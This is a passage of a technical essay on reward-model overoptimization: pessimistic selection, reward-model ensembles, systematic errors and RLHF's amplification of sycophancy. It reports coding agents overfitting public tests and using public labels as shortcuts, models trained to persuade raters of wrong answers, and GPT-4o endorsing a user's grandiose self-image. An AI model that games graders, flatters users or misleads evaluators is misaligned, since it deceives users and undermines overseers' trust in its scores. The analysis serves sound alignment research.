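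Reuse did lead to bad choices in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), which examined systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. The researchers rescored programs written for past contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site, using the contests' private tests. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. On a second problem, three of the four systems improved in public and got worse in private. The problem predicted overfitting better than the system did. If the public and private tests are of the same kind, these reversals come from fitting the particular public cases, which counts as noise here. Comparing the reversals with σ√(2 log n) would require knowing σ, the spread in rating points from one set of cases to another.

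Scores reveal a limited amount of information, but agents can sometimes read the labels too. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), a coding agent builds a classifier from 600 training examples and has up to ten rounds to improve its score on 200 public examples. The researchers use another 200 hidden examples to check whether the improvements are real. The agent can read the public labels, and a run counts as exploitative if its code uses them as a shortcut. Copying all 200 binary labels takes up to 139 nats of information, and the bound on score inflation for that amount is 59 points. A classifier that copies the public labels and guesses on all other examples could therefore score 100% on the public examples and 50% on the hidden ones without violating the bound.

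## Can subtracting a penalty for uncertainty correct the choice?

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty improves a choice if some scores are more reliable than others and the penalties reflect the difference. A penalty can change which candidate wins, whereas the limits on luck in the earlier sections only bound how far the winning score overstates the candidate's value.

Suppose a candidate's score s is off by at most u, so that its true value lies between s − u and s + u. The lower end, s − u, is the candidate's lower confidence bound. A pessimistic rule chooses the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the one with the highest score.

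### What the rule guarantees

Let T be the candidate that the rule chooses and j any other candidate. If every error lies within its limit, then

v(T) ≥ s(T) − u(T) ≥ s(j) − u(j) ≥ v(j) − 2u(j).

The first and last inequalities hold because the errors lie within their limits, and the middle one holds because no candidate has a higher lower bound than T. If j is the best candidate, the chosen one falls short of it by at most 2u(j). This bound on the loss depends only on how well the best candidate was measured.

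For the highest score, the same steps give only v(T) ≥ v(j) − u(j) − u(T), where u(T) is the uncertainty of the winner, which may be the worst-measured candidate. Suppose one answer is worth 5 points and its marks have a standard deviation of 0.1, while a thousand others are worth 2 points each and their marks have a standard deviation of 1. The largest of a thousand normal errors averages 3.2 standard deviations, so one of the poor answers gets the highest mark about 74% of the time. If we set u at 4.6 standard deviations, the good answer's lower bound is about 4.5 and the highest lower bound among the poor answers is about 0.6. Choosing the highest lower bound then selects the good answer almost every time and guarantees a value of at least about 4.1.

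The pessimistic rule's guarantee can mean passing up a better answer. Suppose a grader gives a short answer 5.0 points, give or take 0.3, and a long answer 6.0, give or take 2.0. The lower bounds are 4.7 and 4.0, so the rule picks the short answer, which is certain to be worth at least 4.7. But the long answer could be worth 8.0, so this choice could lose up to 3.3 points, while choosing the long answer could lose at most 1.3. The rule maximizes the guaranteed value, but it doesn't necessarily minimize the largest possible loss or maximize the average value. If the grader's errors average zero and we know nothing else about the answers, the long answer is better by one point on average.

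It may take less work to mark the long answer again. If its uncertainty comes from independent noise, averaging three marks reduces it from 2.0 to about 1.2. If the average stays at 6.0, the lower bound becomes 4.8 and the choice switches to the long answer.

If all candidates have the same uncertainty, subtracting it leaves their order unchanged. Pessimism therefore cannot improve best-of-n sampling when every output's score is equally noisy. It only corrects the value reported for the winner. The correction remains valid after selection because the limits hold for all candidates at once, including the winner.

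### How large the penalty must be

A limit that holds for one candidate named in advance is too narrow for many. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, a single error exceeds kσ in size with probability at most 2exp(−k²/2). For n candidates the probability that any of them does so is at most n times as large. To keep it below δ, we need

u = σ√(2 log(2n/δ)).

With δ = 5%, the penalty is 2.7σ for one candidate, 4.0σ for 64, 4.6σ for 1,024 and 5.9σ for a million. It grows like √(log n), as does the limit on how much noise can inflate the chosen candidate's score, and for the same reason.

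The proof needs a limit on overestimates for every candidate but on underestimates only for the best one, because underestimating a mediocre candidate does no harm. For 64 candidates, splitting the 5% failure probability equally between the two kinds of error keeps the penalty at 4.0σ and lowers the limit on the loss from 7.9σ to 6.7σ.

When a team reuses a test, n must count every candidate that could have come up, not only the ones the team tried. On the 2,500-question test, where σ is 1 percentage point, 200 variants fixed in advance need a penalty of 4.2 points. Ten adaptive rounds could produce ten trillion variants, which raises the penalty to 8.2 points.

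### Shrinking scores toward a prior mean

Smith and Winkler recommended a different remedy for the optimizer's curse, which uses what one knows about the candidates before scoring them. Suppose that true values are normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that candidate j's score adds normal noise with standard deviation σ(j). With the weight w from the normal case of best-of-n sampling, the average true value of candidates with that score is

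μ + w(j)(s(j) − μ), where w(j) = τ²/(τ² + σ(j)²).

The posterior mean shrinks each score toward the prior mean μ, and it shrinks noisy scores most. It already averages over the true values that could have produced the scores, so if the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean introduces no further bias, and no other rule based on the scores gives a higher average value.

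If 0.3 and 2.0 are the standard deviations for the same two answers, then with μ = 4 and τ = 1 the short answer's score shrinks to 4.92 and the long answer's to 4.40, so the short answer ranks higher. With τ = 3 the scores shrink to 4.99 and 5.38, and the long answer ranks higher. The choice changes at τ ≈ 1.95. A high score on a noisy measurement is more likely to reflect real quality when values vary a lot between answers.

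Shrinkage amounts to a penalty of (1 − w)(s − μ), which grows with the score and becomes a bonus for scores below the mean. The penalty in a lower confidence bound depends only on the uncertainty. Shrinkage does better on average but needs a prior, and a bad prior can lead to bad choices. For example, someone who assumes τ = 1 when the true value is 3 picks the short answer and loses 0.39 points on average. A lower confidence bound needs no prior, but in this case it leads to the same choice and the same average loss. Neither method changes the ranking if all candidates have the same prior and noise level.

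### Pessimism in reward models

For a reward model, uncertainty depends on which answers people compared. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives the penalty for a simple case. Each answer has d numerical features φ, such as the output of a pretrained model's last layer before the final score, and its true value is a weighted sum of them. People compare M pairs of answers, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood estimates the weights as ordinary reward-model training does. Pessimistic maximum likelihood considers all weights close enough to this estimate to be plausible, and values each answer using whichever of these weights give it the lowest value.

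The calculation reduces to s − u, where u is a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ))/M) × √((φ − φ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − φ₀)).

The matrix Σ averages the squares and products of the feature differences in the compared pairs. It is large in directions in which the pairs often differed, so u is small there. The vector φ₀ contains the features of a reference answer. It is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in value. If all answers share a feature, comparisons can't reveal how much it adds to their value, but it doesn't affect the choice, and subtracting φ₀ removes it.

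The proof uses the same three inequalities as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen answer falls short of the best one by at most a constant times the best answer's u. This guarantee is useful only if the second square root is moderate for the best answer, which requires that people have compared pairs that differ in the features that set the best answer apart. The comparisons need not cover the bad answers. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, under this coverage condition, no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

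They then constructed an example in which the plain estimate fails. Four answers have different combinations of two features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. People compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the M pairs, and answers 2 and 3 in the other. Answer 2 is worse than answer 3 but wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the most probable weight for the first feature is the largest the model allows, about 1.4 here. For M = 1,000, the results are as follows.

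| Answer | Features | True value | Score after the upset | Uncertainty (answer 4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | −0.9 | 1.5 | 32 |
| 2 | first only | −1.0 | 1.4 | 32 |
| 3 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | second only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The plain estimate picks answer 1, which is worth one point less than answer 4, in 27% of cases, however many times people compare answers 1 and 2. The average loss therefore stays near 0.27 (Zhu and colleagues claim at least 0.1). The uncertainty of answer 4 shrinks as 1/√M, while that of answers 1 and 2 does not shrink, because it depends on a single comparison. The pessimistic choice therefore loses at most an amount proportional to 1/√M.

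The formula also shows which comparison to request next: the pair whose difference in features is most uncertain. But it assumes fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network, and then there is no exact formula for the plausible weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and argue that the usual KL penalty is one, since it keeps the language model close to the outputs that people compared.

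### Ensembles of reward models

The most common way to approximate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five proxy models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters.

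They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which for five normal scores lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

With λ = 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 between the models lowers an answer's score by half a point, and a standard deviation of 3 lowers it by 4.5 points.

For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which is about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. They saw no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty. The mean worked with clean labels but overoptimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with wrong ones (the paper's abstract says 70%). Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, and ensembles of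 three did noticeably worse.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or subtracting a variance penalty reduced it, but did not remove it until the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the final score. When the language model trained on the ensemble's mean with noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that training was finding answers only some of them overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

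Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the difference between two scores, so each reward model could add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt, which would make a minimum or median across models meaningless. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

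Each ensemble combined five of the 25 scorers described earlier, either all from one copy of T5 or one from each of the five copies. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared each method's best-of-n choice with an answer from the original language model. With scorers of the largest size, the choice won 85.3% of the time using a single scorer, 87.3% using the mean of five from one copy, and 90% using the mean of five from separate copies. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and the mean was usually the best method or close to it. More cautious combinations did slightly better for summaries when the scorers were smaller. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, which reduces noise, and little from pessimism.

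Under reinforcement learning, scores from the larger reward model often fell as training went on. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles from separate copies. A language model judge that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models it checks can share their errors.

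### Errors that all members share

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can reveal only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each member's score contains a shared error with standard deviation 1 and an error of its own, also with standard deviation 1. The scores of five members then have a standard deviation of about 1, so the error of their mean appears to have a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, when it is actually 1.10. With 100 members, the apparent figure falls to 0.10, but the actual one falls only to 1.00. A penalty based on the spread protects the choice from the members' individual errors, but the guarantee then applies to the true value plus the shared error.

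The formulaic answers that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' scorers rated highly are a shared error of this kind. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were in list format, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble's members all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

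Ensemble members can agree on a wrong score because similar models tend to extrapolate in the same way to examples unlike their training data. Ensembles therefore underestimate uncertainty for these examples, though they measure it well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the score. Optimization moves the language model's outputs toward examples unlike the training data, where the uncertainty estimates are least reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other methods that ignore distance from the training data, such as switching off random parts of a network and measuring how much its score varies, may have the same weakness.

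Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three reward models with one network that has three separate final layers. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this reached about the same gold reward as three full models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants. One study it cites found that ensembles of small adjustments to a shared network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers. Another study averages the parameters of models trained under different conditions, producing a single model that is more reliable on unfamiliar data. Under the argument above, sharing more of the network should make an ensemble less effective, because its members probably share more of their errors.

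A Bayesian reward model represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over its parameters, rather than as a few trained copies. When scores are weighted sums of fixed features and the weights have a normal prior, the standard deviation of a score has approximately the same form as Zhu and colleagues' penalty. Unlike an ensemble's uncertainty estimate, it grows with distance from the compared answers. But this distance depends on the model's own features. If a flawed answer and a sound one have nearly the same features, they receive nearly the same score and small uncertainty, however different they look to a person.

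### Pessimism without an uncertainty for each answer

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating the uncertainty of each answer. They assume only that the reward model's error has a known root mean square, ε, over the original language model's outputs. The error may be random or systematic, and it may be concentrated in a few outputs. In that case, a selection method can do damage only by making those outputs much more likely.

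To see how much damage, let w be the factor by which a method changes the probability of each output, and let C be the average of w² over the original outputs. Huang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error in the selected outputs is at most

ε√C.

For best-of-n without ties, w is the factor nU^(n−1) from the KL calculation, so C = n²/(2n − 1). The limit on the error is 5.7ε for n = 64 and 22.6ε for n = 1,024. It grows roughly as √n instead of √(log n), because it allows for rare, large errors that assuming sub-Gaussian noise would exclude.

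The pessimistic rule also applies to whole distributions of outputs. A distribution's score is its average proxy score, and its uncertainty is ε√C. The earlier proof shows that if we choose the distribution with the highest lower bound, its true value is at most 2ε√C below that of any other distribution, where C is the other distribution's coefficient. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can reduce the worst-case loss below ε√C/4 when C is at least 16, so pessimism is optimal up to a constant factor.

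Best-of-n cannot match this in general. Their upper bound on its loss has one term that falls as 1/n, for the risk of not drawing a good output, and another that grows as ε√n. Choosing n to balance the two gives a loss of order ε^(2/3), and they constructed cases in which no n does better. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is 0.046 instead of 0.01. However, best-of-n with the right n comes close to the optimum when no output's probability needs to rise by more than a limited factor.

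Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, subtracts a penalty proportional to C, with a weight set by a parameter β. The best distribution under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by (s − λ)/β if s is above a threshold λ, and by zero otherwise. The algorithm samples from it in two steps:

1. It draws N outputs, scores them, and sets λ so that the multipliers average 1.
2. It draws fresh outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first one it accepts, or a random output if it accepts none of N.

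Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. Then λ is 0.55, and the highest-scoring outputs become 4.5 times as likely as before, whether N is a thousand or a million. Now suppose the top 0.25% of outputs are flawed and worth one point less than their scores, while the other scores are correct, so ε = 0.05. The algorithm picks a flawed output 1.1% of the time, and its average true value is 0.84. The best of 400 outputs is flawed 63% of the time and has an average true value of 0.36, less than the 0.50 of a random output. The best of 10 averages 0.88, slightly better than the algorithm, but a developer would have to know to stop at 10.

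Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, using several language models and one public reward model. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's stayed essentially steady or rose. In several cases InferenceTimePessimism also did better than best-of-n when n was not tuned. Its guarantee is only a lower bound, so if its accuracy starts above that bound, more samples can still reduce it toward the bound.

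The best β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown, and ε is hard to estimate because the worst errors may be rare. Someone who checked 200 random outputs in the example above would have a 61% chance of finding no flawed ones. They might conclude that the reward model was nearly perfect and reduce the penalty. With β = 0.00001 and enough samples, the algorithm would pick a flawed output 81% of the time.

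## Why does the limit say nothing about systematic error?

The score of the chosen candidate can differ from its true value because of systematic error as well as noise. On average,

E[s(T) − v(T)] = E[b(T)] + E[e(T)].

The ceiling σ√(2I) applies only to E[e(T)]. The other term, E[b(T)], can be as large as the largest systematic error among the candidates, no matter how few bits the choice uses.

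Suppose the clerk in the proof of the ceiling writes down each answer's whole error, b + e, instead of the noise alone. The independent marking repeats the systematic errors, so b(T) has the same average in both records and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The theorem therefore limits how far the winner's score would fall, on average, if someone marked it again, but not how far that second mark would be from the true value.

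Another reason the limit doesn't cover systematic error is that a quantity that never varies has zero entropy, so no choice can have mutual information with it. If a grader adds 3 points to every flattering answer and otherwise marks perfectly, someone who picks the highest mark can benefit from those 3 points every time with an information usage of zero.

### An example without noise

Suppose 5% of a language model's answers to a question are flattering. A flattering answer is worth −1 but scores +2, so its systematic error is 3. Every other answer is worth 0 and scores 0. The same answer always gets the same score, so there is no noise and the limit on exploiting noise is zero. Best-of-n picks a flattering answer whenever at least one of the n samples is flattering, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

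| n | A flattering answer wins | Average score | Average true value | Average systematic error | Ceiling on luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.37 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.12 | −0.56 | 1.68 | 0 |
| 64 | 96% | 1.92 | −0.96 | 2.89 | 0 |

The true value falls from the start because the other answers are all equally good, so selecting among them cannot raise it. Marking the winner again does not reveal the problem, because the winner scores +2 every time.

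A small n limits how often a flattering answer wins, but not how bad that answer is. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as before, so the best of 4 is flattering at most 20% of the time. If the flattering answer were worth −1,000 and still scored +2, the best of 4 would be flattering just as often, and the average true value would be about −185. Similarly, if one answer in 10,000 is worth −10,000 and scores +2, a random answer is worth −1 on average, the best of 4 about −4 and the best of 64 about −64. A developer who relies on a small n also needs some limit on the harm that the worst overrated answer can do.

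### Attempts to turn systematic error into noise

Counting a reward model's errors as noise is a legitimate convention, because another training run would have produced different ones. The theorem then covers errors that depend on the random seed.

The protection is weaker than it looks, though, because the theorem bounds only the average inflation over training runs. Suppose half of all runs produce a reward model that overrates flattering answers by 3 points, and the other half produce one that underrates them by 3. The errors average zero over runs, so they count as noise with σ = 3. A single coin toss decides which model a run produces, so the choice of answer can use at most 1 bit of information about the errors, and the ceiling on average inflation is 3.5 points. The actual average for the best of 64 answers is 1.4 points, within the ceiling. But a developer trains one reward model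 and uses it on every question. If it overrates flattery, 96% of the chosen answers are flattering, and if it underrates flattery, practically none are. The average describes neither outcome. One bit is enough to do this much damage because all flattering answers share the same error.

We could instead treat the answers as the random draw. The systematic error b then varies from answer to answer, and the inequality that limits luck to σ√(2KL) also limits how much selection raises the average of b. In the flattering example, b is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1.17 over the model's original answers, and the best of 64 has a KL divergence of 2.73 nats from them. The limit is therefore 2.74 points, which equals the actual rise from 0.15 to 2.89. The limit is valid, but here it allows all of the rise that best-of-n produces. A developer would also need to know the distribution of b to calculate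 the limit, and can't learn it from the scores.

Averaging many scorers is another possible remedy, but it leaves the errors they share, as with ensembles of reward models. Suppose a fraction f of the scorers give flattering answers +2 and the rest correctly give them −1. The average score is then 3f − 1. If f is less than a third, this is negative, and averaging many scorers solves the problem completely. If f is more than a third, best-of-64 picks a flattering answer 96% of the time, as before. Adding more scorers of the same kind does not change f.

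The benefit therefore depends on whether the scorers differ only in their random seeds or also in their preference data and the people who supplied it. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one of these reward models. Its scores from that reward model kept rising, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains stopped carrying over to the other. This method detects errors that differ between the halves, but if the people behind both halves liked flattery, flattering answers would raise both scores.

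Collecting more labels from the same people helps least with errors of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard result for reward models that satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption. With M comparisons, the estimate's error relative to the values that best describe the raters' choices shrinks as 1/√M. A lead of 2 points for flattering answers means that raters prefer them to ordinary ones 88% of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated lead is 0.31, and with 10,000 it is 0.03. The true lead is −1, so the extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. They do average out lapses of attention and chance differences in which pairs the raters saw.

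Liu and colleagues also warn that raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Fitting one set of preferences to all of them can bias the reward model, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people does not remove that bias.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no quantity of preference data can remove a reward model's bias toward agreement. It reasons that a comparison reduces everything a rater values to one choice between two answers, and that agreement with the user still influences that choice because it looks like quality. The paper argues for this claim without measuring it, and the claim is too strong if it covers every kind of preference data. Raters who had time to check the facts, or who compared answers that differed only in flattery, would make different choices. The argument does hold for more labels of the same kind from the same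 people under the same conditions.

### Small errors everywhere are harmless

A systematic error can do much damage only if it is large for at least some candidates. If every score is within ε of the true value, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate is at most 2ε below that of the best candidate. In the worst case, the best candidate scores ε too low and the winner scores ε too high. The derivation is the same as for lower confidence bounds, with uncertainty ε for every candidate. The bound does not depend on the number of candidates, so searching more of them cannot raise the loss above 2ε.

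In the flattering example, the average error over the model's answers is only 0.15, but the largest is 3. If the largest error were 0.5, a flattering answer would score at most −0.5 and always lose to an ordinary answer, which scores 0. Small errors everywhere are therefore a minor problem. The serious problem is poor generalization, where a proxy is accurate on ordinary outputs but fails on unusual ones, because selection moves toward the outputs where the proxy fails.

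"Everywhere" is hard to verify because a developer can only check a sample, which may miss the rare errors that selection finds. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it can lead a model to produce outputs that it would practically never have produced before, so a sample of the original outputs would miss them.

### How optimization amplifies a fixed error

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses what happens between a useful proxy and a harmful one. He writes the reward as

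αv + (1 − α)f,

where f is a spurious feature that people reward in the preference data but that has no intrinsic connection with true value, and α measures how well the reward is aligned. In the notation used here, the systematic error is (1 − α)(f − v). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ, in its ideal form, multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. Gans shows that the distribution of true values after training is the original distribution multiplied by

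exp(αv/λ) m(v),

again rescaled, where m(v) is the average of exp((1 − α)f/λ) over the original outputs with true value v.

The factor exp(αv/λ) gives better outputs more weight, and m(v) contains the whole effect of the spurious feature. If f is independent of v, then m(v) is the same for every v and drops out in the rescaling. Training then raises the average true value, though more slowly than a perfect reward would. The proof that independent noise never makes best-of-n worse than a random pick has the same structure, and it too covers fixed errors if they are spread over the outputs independently of value. An error does harm when it tends to be higher for worse outputs, because m(v) then grows fastest for the bad outputs as λ falls and can outweigh exp(αv/λ).

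Gans's example has three possible outputs and α = 0.6.

| Output | Original probability | True value | Spurious feature | Reward | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Over the original outputs, the correlation between reward and true value is 0.88, so a test on random outputs would make this reward look very good. The average true value is 0.743 before training. As λ falls, training first shifts probability from B to A, which raises the average to 0.86 at λ ≈ 0.035, and then shifts it to C. The average falls back to 0.743 at λ ≈ 0.008 and approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero. Best-of-n follows a similar path, with a peak of 0.84 at n = 4 and an average of 0.54 at n = 64. This overoptimization happens without any noise. No error in the table exceeds 0.28, so the loss from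 picking the highest reward cannot exceed twice that, 0.56, and the actual loss is 0.5.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for any behaviour that one can flag in an answer. They apply it to sycophancy, by which they mean agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the model's original answers that agree with the false belief. Let M₁ be the average of exp(βr) over those answers, where r is the reward and β the strength of optimization (1/λ in Gans's notation), and let M₀ be the same average over the answers that don't agree. Optimization changes the share of agreeing answers by

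p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/(pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀).

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when M₁ > M₀. If optimization is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. For best-of-n without ties, the comparison of M₁ and M₀ also works with U^(n−1) in place of exp(βr), where U is again the share of outputs that score below the given one.

Weak and strong optimization can have opposite effects on how common agreement is. Suppose 99% of the agreeing answers score −1, the other 1% score +5, and all corrections score 0. Agreeing answers score −0.94 on average. At β = 0.1, M₁ is 0.91 and M₀ is 1, so agreement becomes rarer. At β = 1, M₁ is 1.85 because the few answers that score +5 dominate the average, so agreement becomes more common. A developer who tested only weak optimization would wrongly expect strong optimization to make agreement rarer too.

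Shapira and colleagues also point out that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), and conclude that amplification effectively disappears in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. This conclusion holds only for moderate optimization. In the flattering example, p(1 − p) is just 0.05, but tilting the distribution raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 28% at β = 1 and to more than 95% at β = 3.

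In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived a correction that penalizes agreement. Among models no more sycophantic than the original, it yields the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. To apply it, a developer needs a way to recognize agreement with false beliefs, so she must already know which systematic error she is correcting.

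### Which errors do reward models share with people?

When evaluators share a preference for some feature of an answer, optimization can amplify that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase that feature while keeping the rest of the content the same, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then gave the pairs to four reward models and to three commercial language models acting as judges.

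The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Over all five features, their scores conflicted with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, their scores conflicted with people's judgments more than half of the time.

People and reward models mostly agreed about lists, conflicting on only about 15% of pairs. But if people choose lists because they look organized, when prose would have explained the subject better, they share the models' error, and comparing the models with human judgment cannot reveal it. All four reward models learned from the same collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it and found that when only one of the two answers had list formatting, annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was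 only 54.4%, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more often than the human judges did, so training had apparently amplified a slight preference in the labels.

For flattery, the result depended on the kind of scorer. The language models that acted as judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time and the reward models were close to that. But a gushing tone is only one form of flattery. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The table shows how often this happened on four sets of questions, counting only cases where the reward model originally preferred the correct answer.

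| Reward model | GSM8K, multiple choice | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

Some of these switches may come from the change of wording rather than the user's opinion, but the rates are high for most models. Size helps, since the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model switched less often than the 0.6-billion one on every set.

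### Correcting one error at a time

*One Bias After Another* reports an attempt to remove the tendency by finding and deleting the direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreement from disagreement. This significantly reduced the switching in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but for the AllenAI model on GSM8K, switching rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The deletion also made DeBERTa less likely to accept correct suggestions. When it had originally preferred a wrong answer on GSM8K and the user suggested the right one, it accepted the suggestion 61.1% of the time before the deletion and 24.6% afterwards.

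Bharadwaj and colleagues instead corrected the data by adding training pairs in which the version with more jargon, length or flattery was marked as worse. Conflicts with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models did not fall. New labels can therefore reduce a systematic error if they target it. But the researchers had to know the five features in advance, and most of the conflict with people remained.

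*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization toward others. Studies it cites found that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher if it states a higher numerical confidence, and that they can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Hedging tends to make answers longer, so a penalty on length may also favour confident answers over hedged ones.

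A written rubric leaves less room for such errors. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that grade an answer on explicit criteria and use preference labels only to learn how much weight each criterion deserves. This makes it harder for them to learn a bias that depends on anything outside the rubric. Developers can also fix the sign of a weight so that, for example, a higher sycophancy score never raises the reward. But the grades can still be wrong. Even with a large penalty for sycophancy, the more sycophantic answer can receive the higher reward if the grader underestimates its sycophancy.

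### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters can also err because they cannot check an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether models had correctly solved programming problems or answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. In the notation used here, b had grown for wrong answers that sounded right.

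*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) re-examined the code and found that much of this may result from the set-up. In the story task, the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the story. The language model was given a story cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. A model with so little of the story cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its arguments more convincing.

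Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with complete stories, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model that could fit the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information was therefore the main obstacle to learning the right answers, but the fall in accuracy also depended on other details of the original experiment, whose effects they did not separate. They repeated only one of the original settings and did not repeat the human study.

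In a reply published with the critique in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that real raters with limited time cannot check long documents either, so a reward model without the story imitates realistic supervision. The dispute is about how often raters are in this position. A user can check a summary of one page against the page, but usually cannot check a review of a thousand lines of code. When people cannot check an answer, their labels lack the information needed to distinguish true answers from plausible ones, and collecting more of the same labels does not add it.

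The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in commercial systems, though the signal there came from users' reactions rather than paid annotators. Lambert cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model endorsed the claim.

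## How many bits do human judgments supply?

A person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, because the choice has only two possible outcomes. Mistakes reduce the amount. Suppose that before the label arrives, either answer is equally likely to be the one the rater really prefers, and that she picks the wrong one with probability q, whatever the pair. Like the unreliable friend's report of a coin toss, the label then carries

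1 − H(q)

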